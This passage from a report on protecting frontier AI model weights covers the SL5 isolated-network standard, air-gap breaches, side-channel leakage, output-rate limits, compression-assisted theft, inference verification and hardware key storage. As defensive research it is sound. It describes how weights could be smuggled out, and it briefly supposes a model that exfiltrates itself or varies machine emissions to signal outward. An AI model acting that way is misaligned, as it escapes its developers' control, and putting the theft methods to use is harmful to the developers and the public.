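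The design has two layers. The outer layer, the SL5 Network, has no connection to any external network, though it may cover several sites, including offices. Inside it are the weight enclaves, which contain the machines that work directly with the protected weights. The standard also calls the enclaves air-gapped, but this stretches the term because each enclave has a controlled channel to the surrounding network, through which people deploy code and send requests. Hardware keeps the weights inside by limiting how much data can leave through this channel.

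To train a new model on an isolated network, a developer first sends outside data to a staging area, physically separate from the internal systems, where software screens it for hostile content. This includes poisoned training examples, which teach a model hidden behaviour, and text written to make a model ignore its instructions. The software quarantines anything suspicious, and people review all of it or a sample. Only data that passes the screening enters the isolated network. The developer also records which version of the screening software checked which data, so that it can repeat the check when the software improves.

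Thiergart and colleagues say that the best available detectors are not good enough against sophisticated attackers, and they list the problem as an open question. People cannot review the data themselves because a modern training set contains trillions of words. The staging area stops ordinary malware from spreading straight into the network, but hostile training data is likely to get through, which they warn could lead to sabotaged research or a model that helps to exfiltrate itself.

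Engineers write and test the training code outside the enclave, then sign it cryptographically. The enclave runs only signed code. It also has no interactive coding environment, so if a run crashes, engineers cannot log in to experiment with fixes. They have to work out the cause from exported logs, write a correction, have it tested and signed, and send it in. Training is still possible under these rules, but mistakes take longer to fix. When the run ends, the finished weights stay in the enclave.

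The rule on signed code hinders interpretability research the most. This research needs direct access to the weights, so it has to happen in the enclave, but it is usually exploratory, and researchers choose each experiment based on earlier results. They will try fewer ideas if the code for each one has to be tested and signed first.

Experiments designed by the protected model run outside the enclave, so unreviewed code never runs beside the weights. The model writes a plan or some code, and the code runs on a confined, low-privilege machine elsewhere in the SL5 Network. It may run there without full human review, which would be far too slow for automated research. To reduce the amount of data leaving the enclave, the model might send out only a high-level plan for a less capable model to carry out, although the developer then gets less work from its best model.

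An employee in a protected office can send a request to the enclave and get back a short answer, perhaps without the model's intermediate reasoning. Employees at home and customers cannot use the model at all. A developer that wants to sell access has to offer a different model or keep a copy outside the standard's protection. The design therefore suits a company only if the bet on internal research is right. A company that depends on selling its best model would lose most of its income.

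### Software updates

Updates pose a problem for any isolated network. RAND expects production systems at SL3 to install critical security updates within seven days, and its higher levels include the same requirement. Meeting that deadline across an air gap requires frequent deliveries, each of which could carry malicious code, but less frequent deliveries leave known flaws unpatched for longer.

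A signature proves who approved an update and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the update is safe. In the attack on the software company SolarWinds, which came to light in 2020, hackers inserted their code before the company signed its product, and about 18,000 customers installed the result. An air gap would have helped, because the hidden code relied on instructions sent over the internet. Code written for an isolated target would not need those instructions.

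The SL5 standard adds testing before code enters an enclave, and RAND's SL5 benchmark would accept software only from the developer itself or an extremely reliable supplier. Both rules reduce the number of deliveries that could go wrong, but they also require the developer to replace or check a large amount of ordinary machine-learning software, which changes every few weeks and relies on many outside packages.

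### Training across several sites

The largest training runs may need more chips than one site can power, so developers want to spread a run over several sites. The SL5 standard allows links between sites in the outer network but requires traffic to pass through at least two encryption devices at each end, one after the other and from different manufacturers. Data leaves the building encrypted twice, so a flaw in one device does not expose it as long as the other remains secure. Thiergart and colleagues take this requirement from the "Rule of Two" of the US National Security Agency (NSA).

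There are good historical reasons to distrust any single supplier. The CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to governments, and weakened its products. RAND cites this as an example of a deliberate backdoor. A second device from an honest competitor would have protected the customers.

A link between sites also leaves the network less isolated than "air-gapped" implies, because the cable crosses ground that the developer does not control. If an attacker taps the cable, the isolation depends entirely on the encryption. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a long-distance link can withstand an attack by a state, even with several encryptors in series. An encryptor should also block all traffic when it fails, so one broken device can cut off a site.

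The rules for weight enclaves are stricter. Each enclave must fit in a single facility, and no network may directly connect two enclaves. Anything larger than the outbound limit has to travel on an encrypted drive. In ordinary multi-site training, each site calculates adjustments to the weights, called gradients, and the sites combine them after every step. For a trillion-parameter model, a full set of gradients at 16 bits per number is 2 terabytes. With 30-second steps, the sites would combine gradients 2,880 times a day, but a daily courier allows only one exchange.

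Thiergart and colleagues suggest one way to deal with this, a form of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that exchanges gradients once a day on physical media. They call the idea speculative and ask for better ones. Research on infrequent exchange makes the idea seem more plausible. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method (2023) combined updates only every 500 steps and matched ordinary training in tests on small language models. At 30 seconds a step, that would still mean an exchange about every four hours, and frontier models are thousands of times larger than those in the tests. Unless somebody finds a workable method, a developer following the standard would have to train its most sensitive models in one very large data centre.

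### Rooms, cables and alarms

The network rules would be of little use if someone could walk in and attach a device, so all the SL5 Network's hardware, and every desk where people use it, has to be inside a "Red Zone". These zones are modelled on ICD 705, the directive American intelligence agencies follow when they build rooms for their most sensitive documents.

A Red Zone has a continuous barrier of walls, floor and ceiling, with soundproofing and no windows unless safety rules require them. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors that stop anyone from following close behind. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are forbidden, which also rules out video calls. Sensors cover the entrances and the interior. Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if protected material is accessible in the room, or within 15 if it is in approved locked containers. A rack of running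 servers probably counts as accessible, so the five-minute limit would apply.

Thiergart and colleagues require enclave traffic that leaves a Red Zone to run through hardened, alarmed conduit, even when the traffic is encrypted. American government practice requires this only for unencrypted traffic.

Inspection is the weaker part. A government agency would normally have its own authorities accredit such a room, but the standard allows the company's chief security officer or site manager to do it. The draft raises the question of whether this gives meaningful assurance. The Y-12 break-in is a reason to doubt that it does, because the site's equipment looked adequate on paper but had been failing for months.

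### RAND's secure inference data centre

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) addresses the problem RAND set aside in 2024, a model that has to answer queries. It proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities that do only inference, the use of a trained model to produce answers. The design divides the facility into strict partitions, uses data diodes for one-way traffic and relies on formally verified protocols for exchanges between partitions.

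A data diode is a device whose hardware lets data pass in only one direction. A typical one has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a sensor at the other, so nothing can travel back, whatever the software on either side does. A firewall also blocks traffic, but it uses software, which an attacker may be able to change. A diode also prevents the receiver from confirming that a message arrived. Most internet protocols rely on such confirmations, so systems with diodes need special protocols and often send the same data more than once.

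An inward diode would be enough for a facility that only received data, but one that answers questions must also send data out. A diode on the outward path stops attackers from sending commands in through it but doesn't limit what leaves, so that path still needs a cap on volume.

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a component meets its specification for every possible input, whereas a test covers only the inputs someone thought to try. It works best on small systems. Klein and colleagues, who verified the operating-system kernel seL4 in 2009, spent about 20 person-years on proofs for 8,700 lines of code. Ordinary machine-learning software has millions of lines, which helps to explain why RAND wants minimal, purpose-built features. A proof also covers only what the specification describes, so a verified component can still leak information through radio emissions if the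 specification leaves them out.

Steve Comer of RAND and the consultant William Young had made similar choices in March in their slides *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026), probably from the same project. They began with the losses they wanted to prevent, then removed every process step and feature the facility could do without. The result was a custom facility with fixed software, no networking, restricted physical inputs and very few people on site. It may work intermittently, and its users must tolerate delay. They concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside".

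Such a facility exists only to answer queries. Each query would enter in a fixed format and pass through the partitions to the machines that hold the weights, and the answer would leave by a separate one-way path. The response time depends on the connection. RAND's August report allows limited connectivity, while Comer and Young rule out networking, which suggests that questions would be sent in batches rather than as a conversation. An analyst studying satellite pictures could probably wait for the answers, but most paying chatbot customers would not.

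A model can't be trained on an isolated system with fixed software, so the developer has to train it elsewhere and bring it in. The training site therefore needs equally good protection, or a thief could steal the weights before they arrive. Fixed software also rules out nearly all research, except experiments that only involve asking the model questions and reading its answers. The system should have fewer flaws because it has fewer features, but updates are rare and deliberate, so a newly discovered flaw stays in place until the next one.

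RAND accepts that these constraints limit general use, and recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It also says that such a facility could be built today with proven technology, whereas in 2024 it considered SL5 out of reach. The change is smaller than it looks, because the 2024 benchmark had to cover training, research and public service, while the new design covers a single task. RAND recommends starting detailed engineering and prototypes, so the facility is still only a design and nobody yet knows how a finished one would hold up against a real attack.

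### How attackers have crossed air gaps

The evidence on isolation comes mostly from older military and industrial networks, which attackers have breached repeatedly. The best-known case is Stuxnet, malware that became public in 2010 after damaging uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, where the control systems had no internet connection. According to the journalists Kim Zetter and Huib Modderkolk, an engineer recruited by Dutch intelligence helped to get an early version inside on a flash drive. Later versions first infected five Iranian companies, including suppliers of industrial control equipment, and spread from there. Stuxnet exploited at least four zero-day vulnerabilities, but people still had to carry it across the gap on portable media.

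The worm Agent.btz reached American military networks in 2008. William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, wrote two years later that it got in through an infected flash drive plugged into a laptop at a base in the Middle East. It spread to both classified and unclassified systems. Cleaning it up took about 14 months, and the Pentagon banned flash drives for over a year.

In a study that RAND cites, the security company ESET identified 17 sets of malware that had used USB devices to reach air-gapped networks over 15 years. ESET suspected that states were behind all of them. Nearly half started automatically when someone plugged in the drive, and many had operated for years before anyone noticed. The count includes only attacks that someone eventually found.

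Air-gapped networks are also sometimes connected to the internet by accident. Many American classified networks run automatic tests for internet access, and one expert told RAND that unintended connections occurred about 300 times a year on such networks. In 2026 several AI developers discovered that test environments they had believed to be isolated had a path to the internet. Organisations therefore have to keep checking their air gaps, and the SL5 standard includes regular exfiltration tests for this purpose.

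The CIA's loss of its hacking tools is a closer precedent for stealing weights than Stuxnet. A weight thief has to get hundreds of gigabytes out of an isolated network, whereas Stuxnet's operators had to get a small program in and needed very little to come out. In 2016 Joshua Schulte, a software developer at the CIA, copied the tools from an isolated network, and WikiLeaks began to publish them in 2017 as "Vault 7". An internal CIA review estimated the loss at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. It found that staff had shared administrator passwords and that the network had no effective controls on removable media. The agency learned of the theft only when WikiLeaks announced it.

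Unless the true figure was near the bottom of that range, one employee took more data from one of the world's most capable intelligence services than a trillion-parameter model occupies at 4 bits per weight. The network's isolation did not stop him because he was already inside it. Air gaps are still useful because they force a remote attacker to find a person, a supplier or a drive, which takes time and risks discovery. RAND's experts expected most ordinary state operations to fail at this. But the drives that carry updates and training data in, and weights between enclaves, are the most likely way through and need the closest control.

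### Leakage by sound, light and radio

Computers give off sound, light and radio waves as they work, and these can carry information across an air gap without any drive or cable. Much of the academic work on this comes from Mordechai Guri and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel. The table gives the highest data rates reported in five well-known experiments, four by Guri's group and one, CASPER, by researchers in South Korea. It also gives the time needed to send a 256-bit encryption key and a half-terabyte model file, calculated by dividing each size by the data rate.

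| Experiment | Source of the signal | Highest rate | Time for a key | Time for 0.5 terabytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fansmitter (2016) | Fan noise | 900 bits an hour | 17 minutes | About 500,000 years |
| CASPER (2023) | Sound from an internal speaker | 20 bits a second | 13 seconds | About 6,300 years |
| AIR-FI (2020) | Radio from memory | 100 bits a second | 3 seconds | About 1,300 years |
| AirHopper (2014) | Radio from a display cable | 480 bits a second | Half a second | About 260 years |
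| LED-it-GO (2017) | Light on a hard drive | 4,000 bits a second | Under a tenth of a second | About 32 years |

Leaking data from many infected machines at once would shorten the times in the last column, but the attacker would have to tell their signals apart. All five experiments required malicious software already on the computer and a receiver nearby, usually within a few metres. RAND reports that many experts consider it infeasible to leak a full set of weights this way, and the measured rates support that view.

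An attacker may, however, be able to steal a cryptographic key without infecting the machine. Daniel Genkin, Adi Shamir and Eran Tromer showed in 2014 that they could recover a 4,096-bit key from a laptop within an hour by listening to the sounds it made while decrypting chosen messages. They could record the sounds with a phone beside the laptop or a better microphone four metres away. Long before that, according to RAND, the CIA studied the emissions of an Egyptian cipher machine and then picked them up with microphones in an office below the Egyptian embassy.

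Governments call protection against such leaks TEMPEST, and the SL5 standard applies it in layers. Shielding around the Red Zone blocks radio signals, and power conditioning keeps outsiders from learning anything from the building's electricity use. The racks that run protected models need their own shielding, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power, between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz. This range includes the frequencies used in both radio experiments in the table. The shielding doesn't cover light or most of the ways sound can travel, so the developer has to rely on soundproofing and the lack of windows for those. The ban on telephones, cameras and microphones removes the most convenient receivers. Thiergart and colleagues add that an advanced model might deliberately vary a machine's emissions to communicate with the outside, so infected computers may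 not be the only source of signals.

RAND's SL5 benchmark specifies added noise and delays to reduce leakage at its source, and requires every response to take the same time so that timing reveals nothing. These measures slow responses, and sealed racks are harder to cool. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled whether racks need the full 100 decibels.

A stolen key is useful only to a thief who also has a file it can decrypt. Under the SL5 standard, weights travel between enclaves on encrypted drives, so a thief could get such a file by stealing a drive. The thief would then need only the 256-bit key, which even the fan in the table could transmit in 17 minutes.

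## Limiting how much data can leave

A computer's fan may be able to leak a key, but it is far too slow to leak the weights. Stealing a file that large requires a fast connection, and the developer controls how fast its connections are. An output-rate limit caps how much data can leave a system in a given time. It slows down an attacker who has already got in through a software flaw, a stolen password or a job at the company and is copying the file, but it does not keep attackers out.

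### Size as the defender's advantage

The theft time is a single division:

**time to steal = effective size of the weights ÷ rate available to the thief**

The effective size is the smallest amount of data from which a thief could rebuild a useful model, and it may be much smaller than the developer's own file. The rate is however much of the outgoing connection's capacity the thief can use, at worst all of it. A connection of 10 gigabits a second, which is ordinary in a data centre, carries 2 terabytes (16 trillion bits) in 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes. The table shows how the time grows as the connection slows. Its last column assumes that a tenth of the 2-terabyte file is enough to rebuild a useful model.

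| Rate available to the thief | 2 terabytes | 0.5 terabytes | 0.2 terabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 100 megabits a second | 1.9 days | 11 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 6 months | 46 days | 19 days |
| 9,600 bits a second | 53 years | 13 years | 5 years |

The slowest rate in the table, that of an old modem, still allows about 300 tokens of text a second. A document of a million characters would take 14 minutes to send at that rate, so a limit that protects weights for decades gives almost no protection to a password, an encryption key or a description of a training method.

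A limit on outbound data only delays a thief, as the fences around nuclear material do, so someone has to notice the theft and cut the connection before it finishes. The delay may also last longer than the model stays valuable. A company that replaces its best model every six months loses little commercially to a theft that takes five years, although a model that can help build a weapon stays dangerous after better ones appear.

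An attacker who controls a server or router can change a limit set in its software, so for SL4, RAND wants the limit built into hardware. One example is a cable that cannot carry more than a certain amount of data.

### RAND's example limits

One option in RAND's SL3 benchmark lets staff run their own code on the weights but limits how much data they can get out. Researchers upload code and data to the server through one interface, and another returns results slowly. RAND gives several example limits for this arrangement and for the higher levels, and the table applies them to a 1-terabyte model.

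| Example limit | Output per month | Time for 1 terabyte | Time for a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3: 1 per cent of the weights a year, in total | 0.8 GB | 100 years | 10 years |
| SL3: 400 kilobytes an hour from one server | 0.3 GB | 285 years | 29 years |
| SL3: quota of one researcher | 1 GB | 1,000 months | 100 months |
| SL3: quotas of 50 researchers together | 50 GB | 20 months | 2 months |
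| SL4: 5 per cent of the weights a year, in total | 4.2 GB | 20 years | 2 years |
| SL5: everything that leaves an isolated network | 50 GB | 20 months | 2 months |

RAND's examples for SL3 mistakenly equate 400 kilobytes an hour with about 100 bits a second. The correct figure is about 890 bits a second; 100 would be roughly right for 400 kilobits an hour. The mistake is harmless, because even the higher rate keeps the yearly total well below 1 per cent.

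The monthly quotas are a bigger problem. One researcher who sends out nothing but weights would need 83 years to finish. RAND also suggests a hard limit on the number of accounts with a quota, for example 50. Fifty colluding researchers, or one attacker who has taken over all their accounts, could send out 600 gigabytes a year, which is 60 times the 1 per cent example. Keeping the total within 1 per cent would limit each researcher to about 17 megabytes a month. RAND's SL3 list also allows up to 100 people this kind of access. If all of them had a quota, the theft would take half as long as with 50.

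RAND advises developers to assume that a model's effective size, meaning the amount of data a thief would need to take, is at least ten times smaller than its size in memory, and preferably to allow for an even greater reduction. Models still perform decently at 4 bits per weight, which cuts a 16-bit file to a quarter of its size. Many frontier models are also mixtures of experts, which consist of many sub-networks and use only a few for each token. RAND thinks that a quarter of such a model's weights might already give a thief dangerous capabilities. The two reductions together leave a sixteenth of the original, and RAND expects thieves to find further savings.

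For a 1-terabyte model, the SL5 limit of 50 gigabytes is 12 times looser than the SL4 example, but other controls make up for it. Data should leave an isolated SL5 network only rarely, and several people have to approve each transfer. The storage device should hold no more than a hundredth of the weights, or 10 gigabytes, so a thief would need a hundred approved transfers to remove the full file. The 50-gigabyte limit is there in case the approvals fail.

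RAND offers all these numbers as examples and asks for more research on where to set the SL4 threshold. Any threshold has to apply to the total across all accounts and connections.

### Systems that serve the public

A popular chatbot has to send out much more data than a research server, which can work with very little output. Suppose a service produces a million tokens a second at four bytes each, which is 4 megabytes a second, or about 346 gigabytes a day. At that rate, it sends out the equivalent of a half-terabyte model every day and a half, or a 2-terabyte model every six days. RAND's SL4 example would allow a 2-terabyte model 100 gigabytes of output a year, which this service would use up in seven hours.

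Dividing the service among many separate sites would not slow an attacker who broke into all of them. RAND allows several protected systems, each with its own copy of the weights. If each system could send out 100 gigabytes a year, it could produce about 800 tokens a second, and the service would need about 1,260 systems. The attacker could take a different slice of the weights from each and finish as quickly as from a single site with the same total allowance.

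Compression can reduce the legitimate traffic. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 needs only 17 bits, about half of the four bytes assumed here, and predictable text can shrink further. If the developer compressed the output to 4 bits a token, the service would send 43 gigabytes a day. The 2-terabyte file would then take at least 46 days to send, but a tenth of the file would still take less than five days.

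These times assume that the thief can use the whole connection, which a developer can make difficult. An inference server performs a single task, so the developer knows what its traffic should look like and can block everything else. The thief then has to hide the weights inside what look like ordinary answers to users, a technique called steganography. Only a small part of each answer can carry hidden data, which reduces the rate in the formula. A thief can respond by reducing the effective size.

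### How far compression shortens a theft

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) studies how small a thief could make the file of model weights. Developers compress models too, but they need the compressed model to run quickly and well. A thief can accept a badly damaged copy and repair it later with some additional training, which costs far less than training a model from scratch.

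They tested this on two of Alibaba's open models, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, which have about 1.5 and 7 billion weights. They compressed each model to three sizes, briefly trained each version to recover lost performance, and then tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25 per cent. For comparison, they used AQLM, an existing method of compressing models for normal use.

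| Model | Bits per weight | MMLU score after repair | AQLM at the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 56.5 | |
| | 2.03 | 55.5 | 50.7 |
| | 1.15 | 54.9 | 23.5 |
| | 0.58 | 48.4 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 70.5 | |
| | 3.01 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| | 2.26 | 61.2 | 60.3 |
| | 1.5 | 48.5 | 34.0 |

The smaller model lost only 1.6 points at 1.15 bits per weight. The repair took a billion tokens, about 0.01 per cent of the model's original training data. Brown and colleagues also gave the same training to a model with random weights. It scored no better than guessing, so the repaired model's knowledge must have come from the compressed file.

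They call this sixteenfold compression, but 16 bits divided by 1.15 is about 14. MMLU also understates the damage. Their measure of how well the model predicts ordinary web text worsened from 3.28 to 3.69, which means the compressed model gave the correct next token, on average, about two-thirds of the probability the original did.

The larger model did much worse, losing 22 points at 1.5 bits per weight. At 2 or 3 bits, the new method was hardly better than AQLM. Brown and colleagues repaired the larger model with only 50 million tokens, a twentieth of what the smaller model got, so more training might have closed part of the gap. Still, the result does not support their suggestion that larger models are easier to compress.

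That suggestion and the claim of hundredfold compression in their summary are based on a different measurement. They compared the compressed weights of several models with the originals and found that the average error fell as the models grew. For Llama-3-70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, the error stayed very low even at 0.1 bits per weight, which would be 160-fold compression. But they did not run the compressed model on any test, and a small average error in the weights does not guarantee that the model still works. Tenfold compression, which RAND already advised developers to allow for, seems well supported on a small model. The evidence for hundredfold compression is weaker, but concerning enough that somebody should test it on a large model.

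Brown and colleagues then estimated how long it would take to steal a model like GPT-4, which they assume has 1.8 trillion weights of 16 bits each, or 3.6 terabytes. In their scenario, the thief has already broken into the server and has to hide the data in answers sent to accounts the thief controls. These make up at most 200,000 of the 100 million daily users, and at most a tenth of what they receive is hidden data. The theft times in the table use these maximum values, and the last column also assumes 32-fold compression, slightly more than the strongest setting the team tested on the small model.

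| What an average user receives each day | Full file | After 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 16 years | 6 months |
| The same, plus an image | 4 months | 4 days |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of speech | 6 days | 4 hours |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of video | 4 hours | 7 minutes |

The type of output affects how long a theft takes even more than compression does. Allowing speech as well as text makes the theft about a thousand times faster. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest limiting transfers inside the data centre too. If a separate system turns text into speech, the server that holds the language model needs only a slow text link. This wouldn't work for a model that produces speech or video itself.

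Brown and colleagues also assume a 0.1 per cent chance of detection each day. At that rate, a text-only theft of the full file would almost certainly fail, while the six-month theft would succeed 83 per cent of the time. At 1 per cent a day, the six-month theft would succeed only 15 per cent of the time. Nobody knows the true figure. They acknowledge that they kept the daily chance constant however active the thief was, although 200,000 fake accounts would probably attract more attention than 200. They also ignored the computing work needed to compress the file on the victim's servers, which might expose the thief.

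Besides limits on output, they tried three ways of changing the weights themselves:

- Extra training made a small model harder to compress, but only by 3 to 10 per cent.
- Regular changes to how the weights are arranged, without any effect on the model's answers, are meant to stop pieces from different days from fitting together. Brown and colleagues could undo this cheaply for a single layer of a model, though recovering a whole model seemed much harder.
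- A hidden watermark in the weights recorded when and where that copy was in use. It took a tenth of a second to add and remained readable after further training.

Brown and colleagues recommend the watermark most strongly because it is cheap and survived their test. It cannot prevent theft, and the developer must obtain the stolen weights to read it, which is unlikely if an intelligence service keeps them to itself. The test was also undemanding. It used 1.2 million tokens of further training, whereas repairing the small compressed model took a billion, and nobody deliberately tried to remove the watermark.

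### Recomputing answers to find hidden data

A developer can also reduce how much data a thief can hide in each answer. Filters that look for long strings of numbers or unlikely wording catch crude attempts, but a careful thief can get past them. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter check, in which a second computer works out what the model should have answered.

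A language model generates text one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one using a random number. The random numbers come from a formula with a known starting value, called a seed, so in principle anyone with the same model, prompt and seed will get exactly the same answer. A thief who hides data in an answer has to change some of its tokens, and comparing the answer with a rerun reveals those changes.

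The check proceeds in four steps:

1. The inference server answers a user's query with a known seed.
2. A separate, isolated verification server receives the query, the answer and the seed.
3. It runs the whole answer through its own copy of the model in one pass and calculates how likely each token was, given the seed.
4. It raises an alarm if the answer contains tokens that an honest server would have been very unlikely to choose.

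The verifier reads the whole answer in one pass instead of generating it one token at a time, so its work takes less computing time. According to Rinberg and colleagues, reading text this way is typically 3 to 10 times as fast as generating it.

Exact comparison fails in practice because chips round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. When two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can change which one the software picks, so the verifier has to accept either. A thief can still hide data in the choice between them. Rinberg and colleagues measured how much honest runs vary and used those measurements to limit how much a thief could send without raising an alarm.

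The method was tested on four open models with 3 to 30 billion weights: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen1.5-MoE-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. On the largest, it cut the information a thief could hide to less than 0.5 per cent of what would otherwise be possible, which makes a theft more than 200 times slower. Stealing a 1-terabyte model through 1 terabyte of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

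The rate of false alarms is less clear. Rinberg and colleagues give it as below 0.01 (1 per cent) in their summary but as 0.01 per cent in their introduction. If the rate applies to whole answers, a service that gives a million answers a day would have up to 10,000 false alarms a day at the first rate and about 100 at the second. A security team could investigate 100 a day, but with 10,000 it would probably learn to ignore them, as the guards at Y-12 did. Some of these alarms would still be useful, because the same check finds ordinary software faults.

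Verification also gives less protection if the thief compresses the weights. With verification, a thief could hide about 1.7 gigabytes a day in the output of the service that sends out 346 gigabytes a day. Stealing a 2-terabyte file would then take more than three years, but a copy compressed fourteenfold would take under three months. That is still far longer than the six days the full file would take without verification, and it gives the developer time to find the intruder by other means.

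The method has two gaps. First, the verification server needs its own copy of the weights, which gives the developer another machine to protect, although that machine only has to send out alarms, so its output limit can be extremely low. Second, Rinberg and colleagues exclude the case of a model that gives away its weights as part of its intended behaviour. The verifier would reproduce such a model's answer and find nothing wrong. This gap matters to anyone concerned about a model trying to exfiltrate itself, a risk the SL5 standard includes.

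### Anthropic's controls and the SL5 rule

At least one frontier developer, Anthropic, has limited outgoing data. It introduced the limits with its model Claude Opus 4, under a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The announcement came on 22 May 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*).

In its own post, Anthropic described more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers without state backing. Many were good practice borrowed from other security-conscious organisations, such as requiring two people to approve access to the weights. Anthropic singled out "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" as more specific to protecting weights. These restrict the flow of data out of the secure computing environments where the weights are kept. In a further passage quoted by the website AI for Less Suffering,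 Anthropic said it expected the limits to become low enough that even an attacker who had compromised much of its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights undetected.

That was a goal in 2025, not a claim about what the controls already did. In its longer report on the same protections, Anthropic expected its first implementation to have faults and hoped to correct them quickly. The delay these limits provide depends on the rate, how much legitimate traffic shares the connection and how quickly staff respond to an alarm. Anthropic adopted the measure earlier than RAND's scale requires. For attackers without state backing, RAND lists an output limit as one of three options, and it requires one on every connection only from SL4. Anthropic has also taken an interest in the verification method, since one of the five people who developed it works there.

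The SL5 standard makes the output limit the last line of defence around its weight enclaves. Thiergart and colleagues also call for traffic analysis and a search for hidden data, but they want the hardware to enforce the limit even if these detect nothing. They don't specify a number, so the developer has to choose a limit low enough that a theft would take too long to be useful, given the model's size and the attackers it expects.

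The encrypted drives that the standard requires for larger transfers can carry far more. One 2-terabyte drive a day moves as much data as a connection of 185 megabits a second. But people can see, count and approve each drive transfer, whereas a theft over a fast connection can look like ordinary traffic.

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the rule depends on the weights being much larger than the output that has to leave. If they are not, the developer needs other controls. This could happen in the laboratory they have in mind, where AI does most of the research. A hundred thousand copies of a model, each writing 50 tokens a second, would together produce 1.7 terabytes a day, nearly the size of a 2-terabyte model. The developer can avoid this by keeping the systems that use the most data inside the enclave and sending out only combined results.

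### The dispute over whether limits work

The RAND experts who debated output limits disagreed as much about the costs as about the benefits. Supporters thought the limits would hardly restrict legitimate work, while critics expected them to severely harm it.

The case for a limit is strong where people need little output. If a thousand employees each receive 100,000 tokens a day from an internal model, they receive 0.4 gigabytes in total. With a daily limit at that level, a 2-terabyte file would take almost 14 years to steal, and a tenth of it would take more than a year. The limit wouldn't interfere with anyone's work, and it would hold against an attacker using a software flaw unknown to the defenders.

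The critics' case is stronger for public services, where legitimate traffic is large enough to carry a model out within days. A limit would also hamper some research. Suppose a model has 100 layers, each producing 10,000 two-byte numbers per token. A researcher who wants to study these numbers on another computer has to export 2 megabytes per token, so a monthly quota of 1 gigabyte covers only 500 tokens, or about 375 words. Researchers can avoid the limit by doing the analysis on the protected server, but then they have to bring in all their tools and wait for security staff to approve them.

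The experts may therefore have had different systems in mind. A low limit is cheap and effective for stored weights, research servers and internal use with modest output. For a large public service, it delays theft by days at best, unless the developer also makes it hard to hide data in the model's answers. After the RAND debate, studies by Brown and Rinberg supported the critics' view of how small a thief can make the file and the supporters' view of how much a developer can slow the theft.

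Neither study settles how well these limits would work as small models improve. RAND warns that they may stop being practical if much smaller models acquire dangerous abilities. A model with 30 billion weights is 15 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight. Fifty researchers with RAND's example quota could together copy it out in nine days.

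## Encrypting stored weights with keys held in hardware security modules

Limits on outgoing data protect a model's weights because the file is large. Encryption protects them even if a thief already has the whole file, because the encrypted weights are useless without the key. A typical key is 256 bits long, and a machine trying a billion billion keys a second would take more than 10^51 years, on average, to find it.

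The developer then has to protect a 32-byte key as well as terabytes of weights. An output limit can't protect a key that small, so the key needs separate storage from which it can't be extracted.

Under RAND's security levels, developers at SL2 and above must encrypt stored weights with at least 256-bit strength, require authentication before anyone uses a decryption key, and hold the keys in a key management system so that no key is stored on disk in readable form. From SL3, a device that stores weights or keys may not run less secure applications or serve other organisations, as cloud machines commonly do.

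### Inside a hardware security module

An HSM is a small computer in a protective shell, usually a card in a server or a box in a rack. It generates keys from random physical noise in its own circuits, so nobody ever sees them. If the operator marks a key as non-exportable, no command will output it in readable form. Any backup leaves the module encrypted, as IANA's backups of the DNS root key do.

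Other computers on the network, including any that an attacker controls, can only send the HSM commands from a fixed list, such as "create a key", "decrypt this" or "sign this". The HSM checks who sent the command and whether the key can be used for that operation, then does the calculation internally and returns only the result. It also runs much less code than an ordinary server, where a flaw in any of many millions of lines might let an attacker read the server's memory.

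The module's shell protects its keys from someone who has physical access to it. In many designs, a mesh of fine wires surrounds the electronics, and sensors monitor temperature and voltage. If someone cuts the mesh or a reading goes out of range, the module erases its keys (zeroisation). A battery keeps this protection working while the module is unplugged.

American federal agencies must use modules that meet the FIPS 140-3 standard. NIST, the US standards agency, divides the standard's requirements into eleven areas, including physical security, authentication and key handling, and sets four security levels. The table is based on *FIPS 140-3*, a validation guide by the consultancy Corsec, with details on keys from the testing company atsec (2024). The entries on erasing keys after tampering and on environmental attacks come from the vendor Futurex's description of the previous version,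 FIPS 140-2.

| Level | What it adds |
|---|---|
| 1 | At least one approved algorithm and production-grade components; staff may erase keys by a manual procedure |
| 2 | Visible evidence of tampering; operators log in by role |
| 3 | The module detects tampering and erases its readable keys; operators log in as individuals; people who each enter part of a key do so over a protected channel |
| 4 | Resistance to extreme temperatures and voltages; people who each enter part of a key need more than one form of authentication |

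A validation shows that a laboratory checked one version of the hardware and firmware against these requirements, not that the module would withstand an intelligence service. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda by Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), points out that the standard was not written with state attackers explicitly in mind. RAND's experts thought top-priority state operations might well defeat such hardware. The attackers would first have to reach the module, though, which is difficult in a guarded data centre.

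### Encrypting a weight file step by step

Developers can protect a large file with a method called envelope encryption, which uses two keys. A data key encrypts the weights, and a master key that stays in the HSM encrypts the data key. For a weight file, it works like this:

1. When training ends, the server with the finished weights requests a data key. The HSM generates one and returns it in two forms, one readable and one encrypted with the master key.
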